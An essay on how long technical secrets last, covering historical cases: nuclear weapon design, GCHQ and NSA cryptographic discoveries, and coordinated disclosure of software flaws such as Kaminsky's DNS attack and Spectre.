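*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to discover how much of the remaining secret of the atomic bomb they could work out for themselves. They had spent the war on radar, so they had never had access to bomb secrets and had no legal duty to keep them. Led by the physicist William Stephens, they each took a topic, read the pre-war papers and the Smyth Report, and reasoned from there. By design, none was an expert in the topic they presented.

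Early in 1946 they sent a book to the publisher McGraw-Hill. Its chapter on the physics of the bomb described implosion. Weapons officials treated even the word as taboo, and the head of the army's declassification office accused the group of having seen secret reports. Stephens replied that "implosion" was in Webster's dictionary. The group's figure for plutonium production was also suspiciously accurate, but it had come from Niels Bohr through the *New York Times*.

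Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised the War Department not to comment on the book at all, because asking for specific cuts would show the physicists which passages were right. Groves insisted on removing the section on bomb design, and the physicists gave in. The book came out in late 1948 and attracted almost no notice. By then 30 or 40 copies of the original manuscript and seminar notes were in circulation, and the publisher had lost the list of who had them.

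The Pennsylvania group needed less than a year to find the principle of implosion, but they already knew that a bomb worked, and the principle alone is a long way from a usable design. William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, also suspected them of picking up hints from former Los Alamos physicists. If he was right, this was partly a leak and not a true rediscovery. The Soviets knew the principle by March 1945. The US government kept it classified for another six years, until 1951, when it released it so that prosecutors could use it as evidence in the spy trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

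### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start *fusion*, in which light nuclei join and release energy. For years American researchers focused on a design by Edward Teller that seemed unworkable. In the spring of 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach. The fission bomb and the fusion fuel would be kept separate, and radiation from the bomb would compress the fuel. The United States tested this approach in November 1952.

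*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) dates the first Soviet record of the idea to January 1954. The Soviet Union tested its version in November 1955, but the American public did not get a description until 1979. A rival therefore had the idea in less than three years, while the public waited about 28.

Britain, France and China followed. The dates below come from Ord, except for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which is dated to a 1955 test. Ord lists a 1953 test, but that bomb got most of its energy from fission.

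| Country | First fission bomb | First hydrogen bomb | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

Of the later countries, only France took longer than the United States to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and only by a year, even though the Americans had to invent the Teller–Ulam idea. This suggests that keeping the idea secret was not a serious obstacle to the others. But the later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and some may have had help, so the comparison can't show how much each discovered alone.

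### Did the Soviets find it themselves?

American physicists began arguing about whether Fuchs's spying had helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before either country had tested such a bomb. Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950, had known about American work on the hydrogen bomb up to 1946 and had told the Soviets about Teller's early design. In May 1952 Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, argued that this information could only have misled them, since every important point in the early work had turned out to be wrong. Teller replied that the successful design was not so far from the early one. He also feared that Fuchs had given away radiation implosion, the use of radiation for compression, which physicists had discussed at Los Alamos in 1946.

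Both positions had political consequences. If Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start, then Robert Oppenheimer and others who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb had put the United States at risk. If Fuchs's information was worthless, they had been right not to support Teller's early schemes.

Evidence from Russian archives later supported each man in part. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarizes the findings of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist who drew on a presidential archive closed to foreign scholars. American work had prompted the Soviets' interest in hydrogen bombs. Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion, although he told the FBI he had not. But the Soviet designers, like Teller before 1951, did not see its significance, and they kept trying to make Teller's failed design work until early 1954.

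Wellerstein and Geist think the Soviets reached the right idea by improving their own bomb, the *Sloika* or "layer cake", which they tested in August 1953. Conventional explosives were too weak to compress it properly, and the January 1954 memo proposed using a fission bomb instead. Even afterwards, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle, which would be odd if they had stolen the design. Wellerstein and Geist also note that the Russian security services never claimed credit, even though this would have embarrassed Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer who became a dissident.

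Some authors still believe that a spy gave the design away. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman blamed an agent at Los Alamos in their book *The Nuclear Express*. *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (Physics Today, 2008) reported that historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating. The FBI learned in 1955 that Seborer was a spy, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the public did not hear of him until 2019, so another spy who has never been publicly named can't be ruled out. But the available documents favour Wellerstein and Geist's account, and the Soviets probably found the decisive idea themselves, starting from ideas that included some of Fuchs's.

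Testing a bomb also gives away information, because the fallout drifts across borders. A panel that included Bethe and Enrico Fermi worked out from the debris of the 1953 Soviet test that the bomb used enriched uranium and was not a Teller–Ulam design, and that fusion had contributed to the explosion. The Soviets apparently learned nothing of interest from the American test of 1952.

### The Progressive case

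The secret lasted so much longer in public partly because few people challenged it. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue in which Bethe discussed the hydrogen bomb. Bernstein, who knew Bethe well, says Bethe was scrupulous about secrets, but the commission objected because it thought an article on the subject by someone of his standing was revealing in itself.

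In 1979 the antinuclear activist Howard Morland wrote an article for the political magazine *The Progressive* in which he claimed to explain the Teller–Ulam design. The Department of Energy declared the article secret under the law that makes weapons data "born classified" and obtained a temporary injunction against publication. The appeal judges doubted that something Morland had derived from readily available information could be a secret. The government dropped the case before they ruled, and the magazine printed the article that November.

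The government might have protected the secret better by ignoring Morland. Wellerstein observes of the Pennsylvania book that a failed attempt at censorship confirms information readers would otherwise have taken for speculation. Many people would have doubted an amateur's account of the hydrogen bomb if the government hadn't gone to court over it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, officials tried to measure how much protection came from keeping bomb designs secret. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts worried about an unknown "Nth country" that might come next. So the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked newly qualified physicists to design a bomb without secret information. The project ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

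Documents released by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for declassification, describe how the experiment worked. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the design. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only open literature and unclassified help, such as computer time. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. Their goal was to design a bomb that a small country could build in small numbers and that would significantly affect its foreign relations.

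The team could have finished much sooner with a simpler uranium design like the one used at Hiroshima. They chose plutonium implosion partly because it had more potential for development and partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results. The team completed its design in December 1966, with about three person-years of work. After a hypothetical test, the project's supervisor, James Frank, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

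Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three PhDs could have done it. The three reported possible leaks of secret information, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors. They designed a fission bomb on paper but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that secrecy about design could delay a determined government by more than a few years.

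### Why the bomb spread slowly

The Nth country would have spent far more on making the material than on the design. The project's planners estimated that plants to produce plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Likewise, in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, separating uranium isotopes took about 60 percent of the budget and all the scientific work only 8 percent, by Ord's figures.

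President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Secrecy about the bomb's design can't explain much of the difference, since the principle of implosion has been public since 1951 and good physicists could work out a design from there. The difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium explains more, as do treaties, alliances and many governments' decisions not to try. Gordin notes that no country has built its first bomb faster than the Americans did, although every later one knew that a bomb was possible.

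Secrets about how to make the material could therefore matter more than secrets about the bomb. During the war the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges and gave up. Small teams later got centrifuges to work, and the machines became about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives, according to Ord. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, developed one such design while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956 he attended a centrifuge meeting in Holland, realised that his design was far better than any presented there, and joined the industry. Bernstein says that all of Iran's enrichment centrifuges are modified versions of Zippe's design.

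The head of the American declassification office still saw a modest reason to keep bomb designs secret. He said of implosion in 1946 that the War Department would prefer potential enemies to "work out for themselves" how to do it. The National Security Archive is still appealing against redactions in the Nth Country documents, but it agrees that weapon designs deserve special protection, even though it considers access to material the bigger barrier. Selden later worried that a skilled and well-funded terrorist group could build a bomb.

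Wellerstein is more doubtful that nuclear secrecy ever had one coherent purpose. In a reply published with Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues' reviews of his book *Restricted Data*, he says its aims kept changing. At first, scientists hoped to keep German physicists from thinking about chain reactions. Later, officials wanted to keep Congress from shutting down the Manhattan Project, to surprise Japan, to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and to stop terrorists. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, Wellerstein argues that controlling enrichment plants would control the spread of the bomb even if secrecy were "incomplete or non-existent", and that the real obstacle to such control has been political.

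The official case for secrecy is strongest when applied to terrorists who might steal material but could not spend three years on a design. A government that can build a reactor or an enrichment plant can probably also find three good physicists, so the case is much weaker when applied to governments.

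## How far ahead did secret agencies stay in cryptography?

A government that learned how an atomic bomb worked still had to spend years making the material for one, but anyone who understands the mathematics of a cipher can use it on a cheap computer. In the 1970s, two intelligence agencies knew mathematics that academic researchers did not. Britain's GCHQ had public-key cryptography, and its lead lasted three to six years. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the computer company IBM had a powerful method of breaking ciphers, which outsiders took about sixteen years to publish.

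### Sending secrets without a shared key

Older ciphers depend on a *key*, a secret number or machine setting that the sender and the receiver must both have. They can't send the key over the line they are trying to protect, so somebody has to deliver it beforehand. Every pair of correspondents needs a different key, so 1,000 people who all want to write to each other privately need 499,500 keys. Ellis recalled that this key-distribution problem troubled the armed forces in the 1960s.

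The wartime report that set Ellis thinking came from Bell Telephone Laboratories. It described a telephone call in which the recipient adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the recipient knows what was added and can subtract it. Although the scheme was too awkward to use, it needed no shared secret, because the recipient disguised the message.

Ellis's 1970 proof applied the same principle to ordinary encrypted messages. He imagined three enormous tables of numbers, which an enemy could also have. The receiver picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the second table to disguise the message. The receiver then recovers the message using the third table and the secret number. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody else can work out the message. Tables of that size would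 be impossible to make, and Ellis claimed only that a solution existed in theory, in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*.

Clifford Cocks, who joined GCHQ in 1973 after studying mathematics at Cambridge, replaced the tables with prime numbers. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding the primes from their product is very hard. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published a slightly more general version in 1977, now known as RSA after their initials.

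RSA works with remainders, as an example with small numbers shows. Suppose the receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, called the *modulus*. The receiver then subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 2 × 10, to get 20, which stays secret. The receiver also publishes an exponent that has no factor in common with 20, such as 3, and works out a private exponent that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. The private exponent can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21.

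Anyone can now send the receiver a secret number. To send 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31, but needs the secret 20 to find the private exponent, and must factor 33 into its primes to get it. This is easy for 33, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, every published method is far too slow on an ordinary computer.

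In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) used the modulus itself as the public exponent. With the primes 3 and 11, the sender would calculate 4³³ instead of 4³, though both happen to leave a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Cocks estimated that an interceptor's work would grow roughly with the fourth root of the modulus, so a 100-digit modulus would take about 10²⁵ steps. The sender's work would grow only with the square or cube of the number of digits.

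A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson brought Ellis a different scheme, in which the message crosses the line three times. He later simplified it into a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3, calculates 2³ = 8 and announces 8. The other secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and announces the remainder, 5. The first person then calculates 5³, the second calculates 8⁴, and both get a remainder of 4 when they divide by 11. They can use this remainder as a key, although neither of them sent it. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper who saw only the announcements could not work out the key.

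### How long each lead lasted

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, was probably the first outsider to find a way round the key-distribution problem, in the autumn of 1974. In his scheme, one person sends another a large number of puzzles, each hiding a different key and an identifying number. The recipient solves one at random and sends back its number but not the key. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle hid that number and has to solve half of them on average to find it. Merkle's paper did not appear until 1978.

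In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, presented the general idea of public-key encryption at a computer conference, but they had no practical method. GCHQ was not much alarmed. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, describes a secret paper of July 1976 in which Ellis judged that the two had little idea how to make it work. Diffie and Hellman found their key-agreement method a month later. On 15 October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, recorded that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the idea, was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

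| Step | Inside GCHQ | Outside | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy is possible without a shared key | January 1970 | Autumn 1974 (Merkle, unpublished); June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | Nearly 5 years to rediscovery, 6 years 5 months to public |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key agreement using powers | January 1974 (three-pass version); August 1976 (simple version) | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months, or 3 months |
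| Digital signatures | No known GCHQ invention | 1976 | None |

GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to a workable cipher, while the outsiders took ten months, from the June conference to the MIT memo. By publishing the problem, Diffie and Hellman reached mathematicians they had never met, whereas Ellis, who thought he was weak in number theory, could share it only with colleagues. Outsiders were soon ahead on some questions. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the closed community had anticipated the scheme Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977, though it later proved weak.

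A *digital signature* uses the same mathematics in reverse. The owner of a private key marks a message with it, and anyone can check the mark with the public key. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier says in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that the idea never occurred to the British.

GCHQ's earlier discovery of non-secret encryption leaked slowly. Campbell (1999) reports in *Going to war over prime numbers* that Diffie heard in the early 1980s that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had claimed the discovery for the NSA. Nobody has substantiated the claim, and the NSA could easily have learned the idea from GCHQ. In 1982 Diffie tracked Ellis down in Cheltenham and asked how he had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis wrote his own account in 1987, but GCHQ released it only in December 1997, after his death on 25 November.

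Some historians were unhappy with the release. Campbell reports that GCHQ put the papers online but would not provide original copies, so readers could not rule out later improvements to the text or the dates. The Aperiodical reported that GCHQ has since partly answered this objection by publishing two of Ellis's papers from 1970. With Arenth's memo as further evidence, the order of events seems secure, since an American official writing in October 1976 had no reason to invent a 1974 British paper by Williamson.

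### Why GCHQ did so little with it

Schneier argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without understanding its significance. Armies hand out keys down a chain of command, and soldiers seldom need to talk privately with strangers, whereas businesses and their customers constantly do. This is a good explanation for the absence of digital signatures from GCHQ's work. Schneier's further claim that the British did not see the idea as a solution to the key-distribution problem is less convincing, since Ellis says that he started from that problem.

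GCHQ's own papers suggest that non-secret encryption was slow and its security uncertain. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough to disguise some 200 characters of text. He began the note by admitting to "an embarrassing position", because he had come to doubt the whole theory. He could not prove that his method was secure, and this worried him even though, as he said, nobody could prove it of GCHQ's ordinary ciphers either.

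Campbell blames the closed community. An academic with the same doubts could have consulted the best number theorists in the world, while Williamson could only hope that someone who knew more number theory would find suitable numbers. He also regretted that he could not follow the published research on how hard such calculations are. Campbell has a point, but the machines of the time were also an obstacle. The first American military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, did not appear until the 1980s, years after the mathematics became public.

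Secrecy also kept the idea from people on the agencies' own side. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties told Campbell that he first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American*. He started work immediately, and by 1986 American monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan contained RSA. "You did more with it than we did," Ellis later told Diffie.

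### Breaking ciphers by comparing messages

The NSA's longer-lived secret was a method of attack, like the quantum circuits that Google withheld in 2026. It concerned the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 after a bank asked for a way to protect the messages its cash machines sent. The US government adopted DES as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole cipher, but neither IBM nor the NSA, which had advised IBM, would explain the reasons for its design.

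DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 *bits* (ones and zeros), using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the block with part of the key, then puts the result through eight fixed tables, called *S-boxes*, which each replace six bits with four. The tables are public and only the key is secret.

An attacker can't follow a single message through the cipher, because unknown key bits change it in every round. *Differential cryptanalysis* instead follows the difference between two messages. DES combines message and key with a rule that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they don't. By the same rule, the difference between 1100 and 1010 is 0110. Combining each with the key 0111 gives 1011 and 1101, which still differ by 0110, and any other key would also leave the difference unchanged. An attacker who chose both messages therefore knows the difference entering the first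 round's tables without knowing anything about the key.

The tables change the difference unevenly. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example from the first table. There are 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, and 16 conceivable differences between their outputs. A perfectly even table would produce each of the 16 twice. Only eight of them occur, and one, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs, so guessing 0010 would be right a quarter of the time.

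The attacker makes a bet like this for every table that the difference touches, round after round, to predict the difference near the end of the cipher. The prediction holds only if every bet succeeds. If the difference touches ten tables and each bet has a one-in-four chance, that happens for about one pair in a million. The attacker therefore needs to get an enormous number of chosen pairs encrypted by the machine that holds the key, and then looks for outputs that differ as predicted.

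The attacker uses those pairs to find the key. From the output, the attacker can read what went into the last round before the key was mixed in, and the prediction gives the difference that should have come out of that round's tables. Only some values of the key bits are consistent with both. Wrong values fit some of the pairs by chance, but the right one fits every pair that followed the predicted path, so after enough pairs it fits more of them than any other value.

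### The clue in the tables

Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, confirmed in 1994 that the IBM team had known all this by 1974. They called the method the "T attack" and designed the tables to resist it. One of their rules was that no input difference could produce the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs, so 0010 is as good a bet as the designers allowed. Other rules made any difference spread quickly to more tables, so that an attacker had to win more bets.

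After talks with the NSA, IBM kept these rules to itself. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. But the silence led many people to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it could read the messages. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the agency had indirectly assisted with the tables and had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. Nobody could confirm this from the tables without knowing which attack they were meant to resist.

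Academic researchers worked out the method in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. That same year, Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, and Eli Biham began working on the method. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES reduced to eight rounds, but did not reveal how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir soon published several papers of their own.

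Once outsiders knew the attack, they could try it on DES and on ciphers with randomly chosen tables. DES was much harder to break, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about the attack when it designed the cipher, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*. Biham and Shamir needed about 160 trillion chosen messages to attack the full cipher. This was fewer than the 72,000 trillion possible keys, so in a sense they had broken DES. But the victim's machine would have to encrypt all those messages, whereas an attacker can try every key on their own computer. Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible.

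Georgy Flerov could infer from missing papers that the Americans had a bomb project, even though he didn't know how to build a bomb. The clue in DES was much less likely to expose the secret. IBM published the tables in the 1970s, and other researchers worked out several of the design rules from them, but only someone who already knew the attack could understand the reason for the rules.

### Why this secret lasted longer

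IBM's secret lasted about 14 years before outsiders began to rediscover the method and 16 before they published it. Coppersmith confirmed after 20 years that IBM had known it. The NSA may well have known the method before IBM did, and if so, its lead was longer. By comparison, GCHQ's longest lead over published work was less than six and a half years.

Part of the reason may be the number of people working on each problem. By the mid-1970s anyone who thought about computer networks could see that strangers would need to exchange keys, and Merkle and Diffie each looked for a way to do it. Attacking ciphers like DES, by contrast, was specialised work, and there were few public ciphers to practise on. Even in 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein,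 1982).

DES probably helped to hide the attack. It was the obvious cipher to attack, and its designers had strengthened it against this method, so a researcher who experimented with differences would have got discouraging results. It can't be a coincidence that den Boer and Murphy both worked on FEAL, whose designers had taken no such precautions. An agency can also use a method for breaking other people's ciphers in secret for years, whereas GCHQ would have had to put public-key cryptography into equipment for large numbers of people to benefit fully from it.

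These dates measure only how long academics took to catch up. The NSA worried about foreign governments, and no public record shows when, or whether, Soviet cryptographers found either secret. If they had found differential cryptanalysis in 1980, they would have had good reason to keep it secret too.

### The NSA tries to restrain outsiders

By 1977 independent academics were making their own discoveries in cryptography, and the NSA first approached their source of funding. In April two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on ciphers. The NSF had checked two years earlier and found no such directive for research. The visitors remarked that "they would have to get a law passed", according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The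 Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

That July Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference where researchers would present new work on ciphers. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. He warned that the speakers and the IEEE might be breaking the law on arms exports, which covered cipher equipment and information about it. The penalties included fines of up to $100,000 and two years in prison. The IEEE went ahead, but Stanford's lawyers were reluctant to defend a graduate student in court, and the student's supervisor gave the paper instead, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984).

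The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas. Their opinion was not binding, and the rules stayed in force.

Also in 1978, the NSA had the patent office impose secrecy orders on two inventions. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee had designed a cipher device, and a group in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted his order in June and Nicolai's in October.

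Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that "we should err on the side of national security". He also denied that the Davida order had interfered with academic freedom, since Davida would have had no trouble if he had published in a journal instead. Inman's defence of the NSA also showed how little secrecy orders could do, since they applied only to inventors who sought a patent. Anyone who cared more about credit than royalties could avoid them by publishing first.

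In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his next project, because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency might classify the results. The NSF gave him the grant that December, but required him to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated new ones. MIT was already sending its cipher papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

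### Voluntary review

Inman asked for talks with the universities, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The NSA wanted a law requiring authors to submit papers before publication. The group rejected the idea in 1981, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

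It proposed a voluntary system instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to journals, and the agency could ask for cuts or delays, giving reasons as far as it could. An author who objected could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step to a compulsory one.

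Sources disagree about how many researchers took part. Pierce considered the system a failure and quoted a verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein reported that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedures, which is a lot for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Even if participation was high, the system withheld very little, since the NSA had security concerns about only two of the 46 papers and settled both with the authors.

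The NSA was not satisfied either, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Authors submitted papers to the NSA and to journals at the same time, so reviewers could have a dangerous result before the agency had read it.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 authorized the orders against Davida and Nicolai. An order under the act lasts a year, but the agency that requested it can renew it indefinitely. Old orders stayed in force without renewal or review until March 1979, because Congress had let them run until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950.

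In 1950 a patent lawyer for the US Navy explained why the government would want to hide inventions it was already using openly. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the navy's new ship paint and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time, but a patent application for the same paint "is a book which tells the complete story". A patent has to explain how the invention works, so publishing it reveals the method even if the object itself reveals little.

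Some secrecy orders only forbid export and let the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, while others impose full classification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Inventors can claim compensation, but few succeed. The House committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested. It also found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

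The number of patent secrecy orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and for the next two decades stayed between 4,100 and 5,100. At the end of September 2024 it was 6,471, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The patent office imposed 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, nearly three times as many as the year before, though only two were for the NSA. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave a later figure of 6,543 and said that 18 orders in fiscal 2025 were imposed on private inventors with no government connection.

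Few secrecy orders on inventions cover ciphers, but those that do include some of the oldest. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the NSA had only seven orders left in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

### Was the NSA right to try?

The NSA had serious reasons to worry about published cryptography research. Its predecessors' codebreaking had helped win the Battle of Midway, and in 1972 the agency read Soviet negotiating positions during arms talks. Published research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or show them that their existing ones were weak. It might also expose weaknesses in American ciphers, which the government could not quickly replace. Wallerstein noted that some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing new devices to last through 2030. A seemingly harmless paper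 might therefore endanger machines that would stay in use for decades.

Inman wanted powers like those over nuclear weapons data, which are "born classified". The House committee found no evidence that existing law treated ciphers this way. Wallerstein recognised at the time that there was also a security argument against such powers, because American banks and businesses increasingly depended on computers and needed strong ciphers to protect themselves from fraud and foreign sabotage.

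Bellovin (2011), in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, concludes that voluntary review did not stop or even slow research. He concedes that widespread knowledge of ciphers may have hurt the NSA's intelligence gathering, but thinks the agency "won by losing", because civilian cryptography served its larger purpose of protecting the country. In the 1990s, for example, criminals copied the identities of other people's mobile phones, largely so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls. Phones that prove their identity cryptographically ended this practice.

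Bellovin is clearly right that the NSA did not stop the research. Whether the country gained overall is harder to judge, because the benefits, such as encrypted online purchases, are public, while the losses are classified. In 1979 an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, predicted that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as outsiders discovered ideas the agency thought only it knew. Some forty years later, Bomgardner, writing for the agency's own history centre, judged that the NSA had continued to do its job successfully, often with help from academics such as Diffie.

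## Can software flaws be kept secret long enough to fix them?

People who find flaws in software usually need to keep them secret for only weeks or months, until somebody has written a fix, whereas GCHQ and the NSA wanted to keep their mathematics secret for as long as possible. Coordinated disclosure has a stated purpose and a planned end date, so its success can be judged afterwards by whether the secret lasted long enough. In several well-known cases, the secret got out only a few days or weeks early, when the fix was mostly ready but many users had not installed it.

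### How an embargo works

Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers confirm it, then write and test a fix. They may send the fix in advance to companies that distribute the software or run it for many customers, on condition that everyone keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date. This period of secrecy is called an *embargo*. When it ends, the maintainers publish the fix and users can install it.

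Many finders also set a deadline. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, normally gives a software maker 90 days and then publishes the flaw even if there is no fix. Without such a threat, a company may do nothing. Bellovin writes in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* that too many companies deny reports or threaten the finder with legal action, and that they fix many flaws only because somebody has published them or might.

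Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. If the new version checks that an uploaded file fits into the memory reserved for it, the old version evidently didn't, and an oversized file may break the old version. Anyone who has not updated is then in more danger than before. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber disclosed a flaw that let strangers run their own code on sites using WordPress, a popular website builder. Tools for exploiting it were public within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026).

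### Four embargoes

Around 1990 Bellovin, then at AT&T, worked out an attack on the domain name system, or DNS, which translates website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. DNS servers save recent answers, so an attacker who plants a false one can send visitors to the wrong machine. Bellovin decided not to publish his paper and shared it only with trusted colleagues and CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems. Attackers eventually used the method, and he never learned whether someone had leaked, stolen or rediscovered it. He published the paper in 1995 and concluded that he had been wrong to hold it back, because the delay mainly hindered work on countermeasures.

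In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a much faster way to plant false answers in DNS servers. A server attached one of 65,536 numbers to each query and accepted only a reply with the same number. A forger who guessed wrong usually had to wait until the server sent the query again, which could take hours or days. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could make the server look up one nonexistent address after another at the same site. Each query allowed new guesses, and one correct guess could redirect the whole site.

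The main software makers met secretly in March and released their fixes together on 8 July. They chose a fix that revealed little about Kaminsky's trick, because it helps against any forged reply. Servers would also vary the numbered channel, or port, from which they sent each question, so that a forger had to guess among up to about four billion combinations. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until a conference talk on 6 August, but on 21 July one of them guessed the trick in public, and a security company that knew the details accidentally confirmed it. Attack code was available two days later. The embargo lasted long enough to write the fix, but many internet providers had not yet installed it.

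The Spectre and Meltdown flaws were in processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work but leaves traces that another program can use to infer secret data. Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip makers about the flaws in June 2017, and other researchers found them independently in the following months. Because the fixes required deep changes to operating systems, the companies planned to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days.

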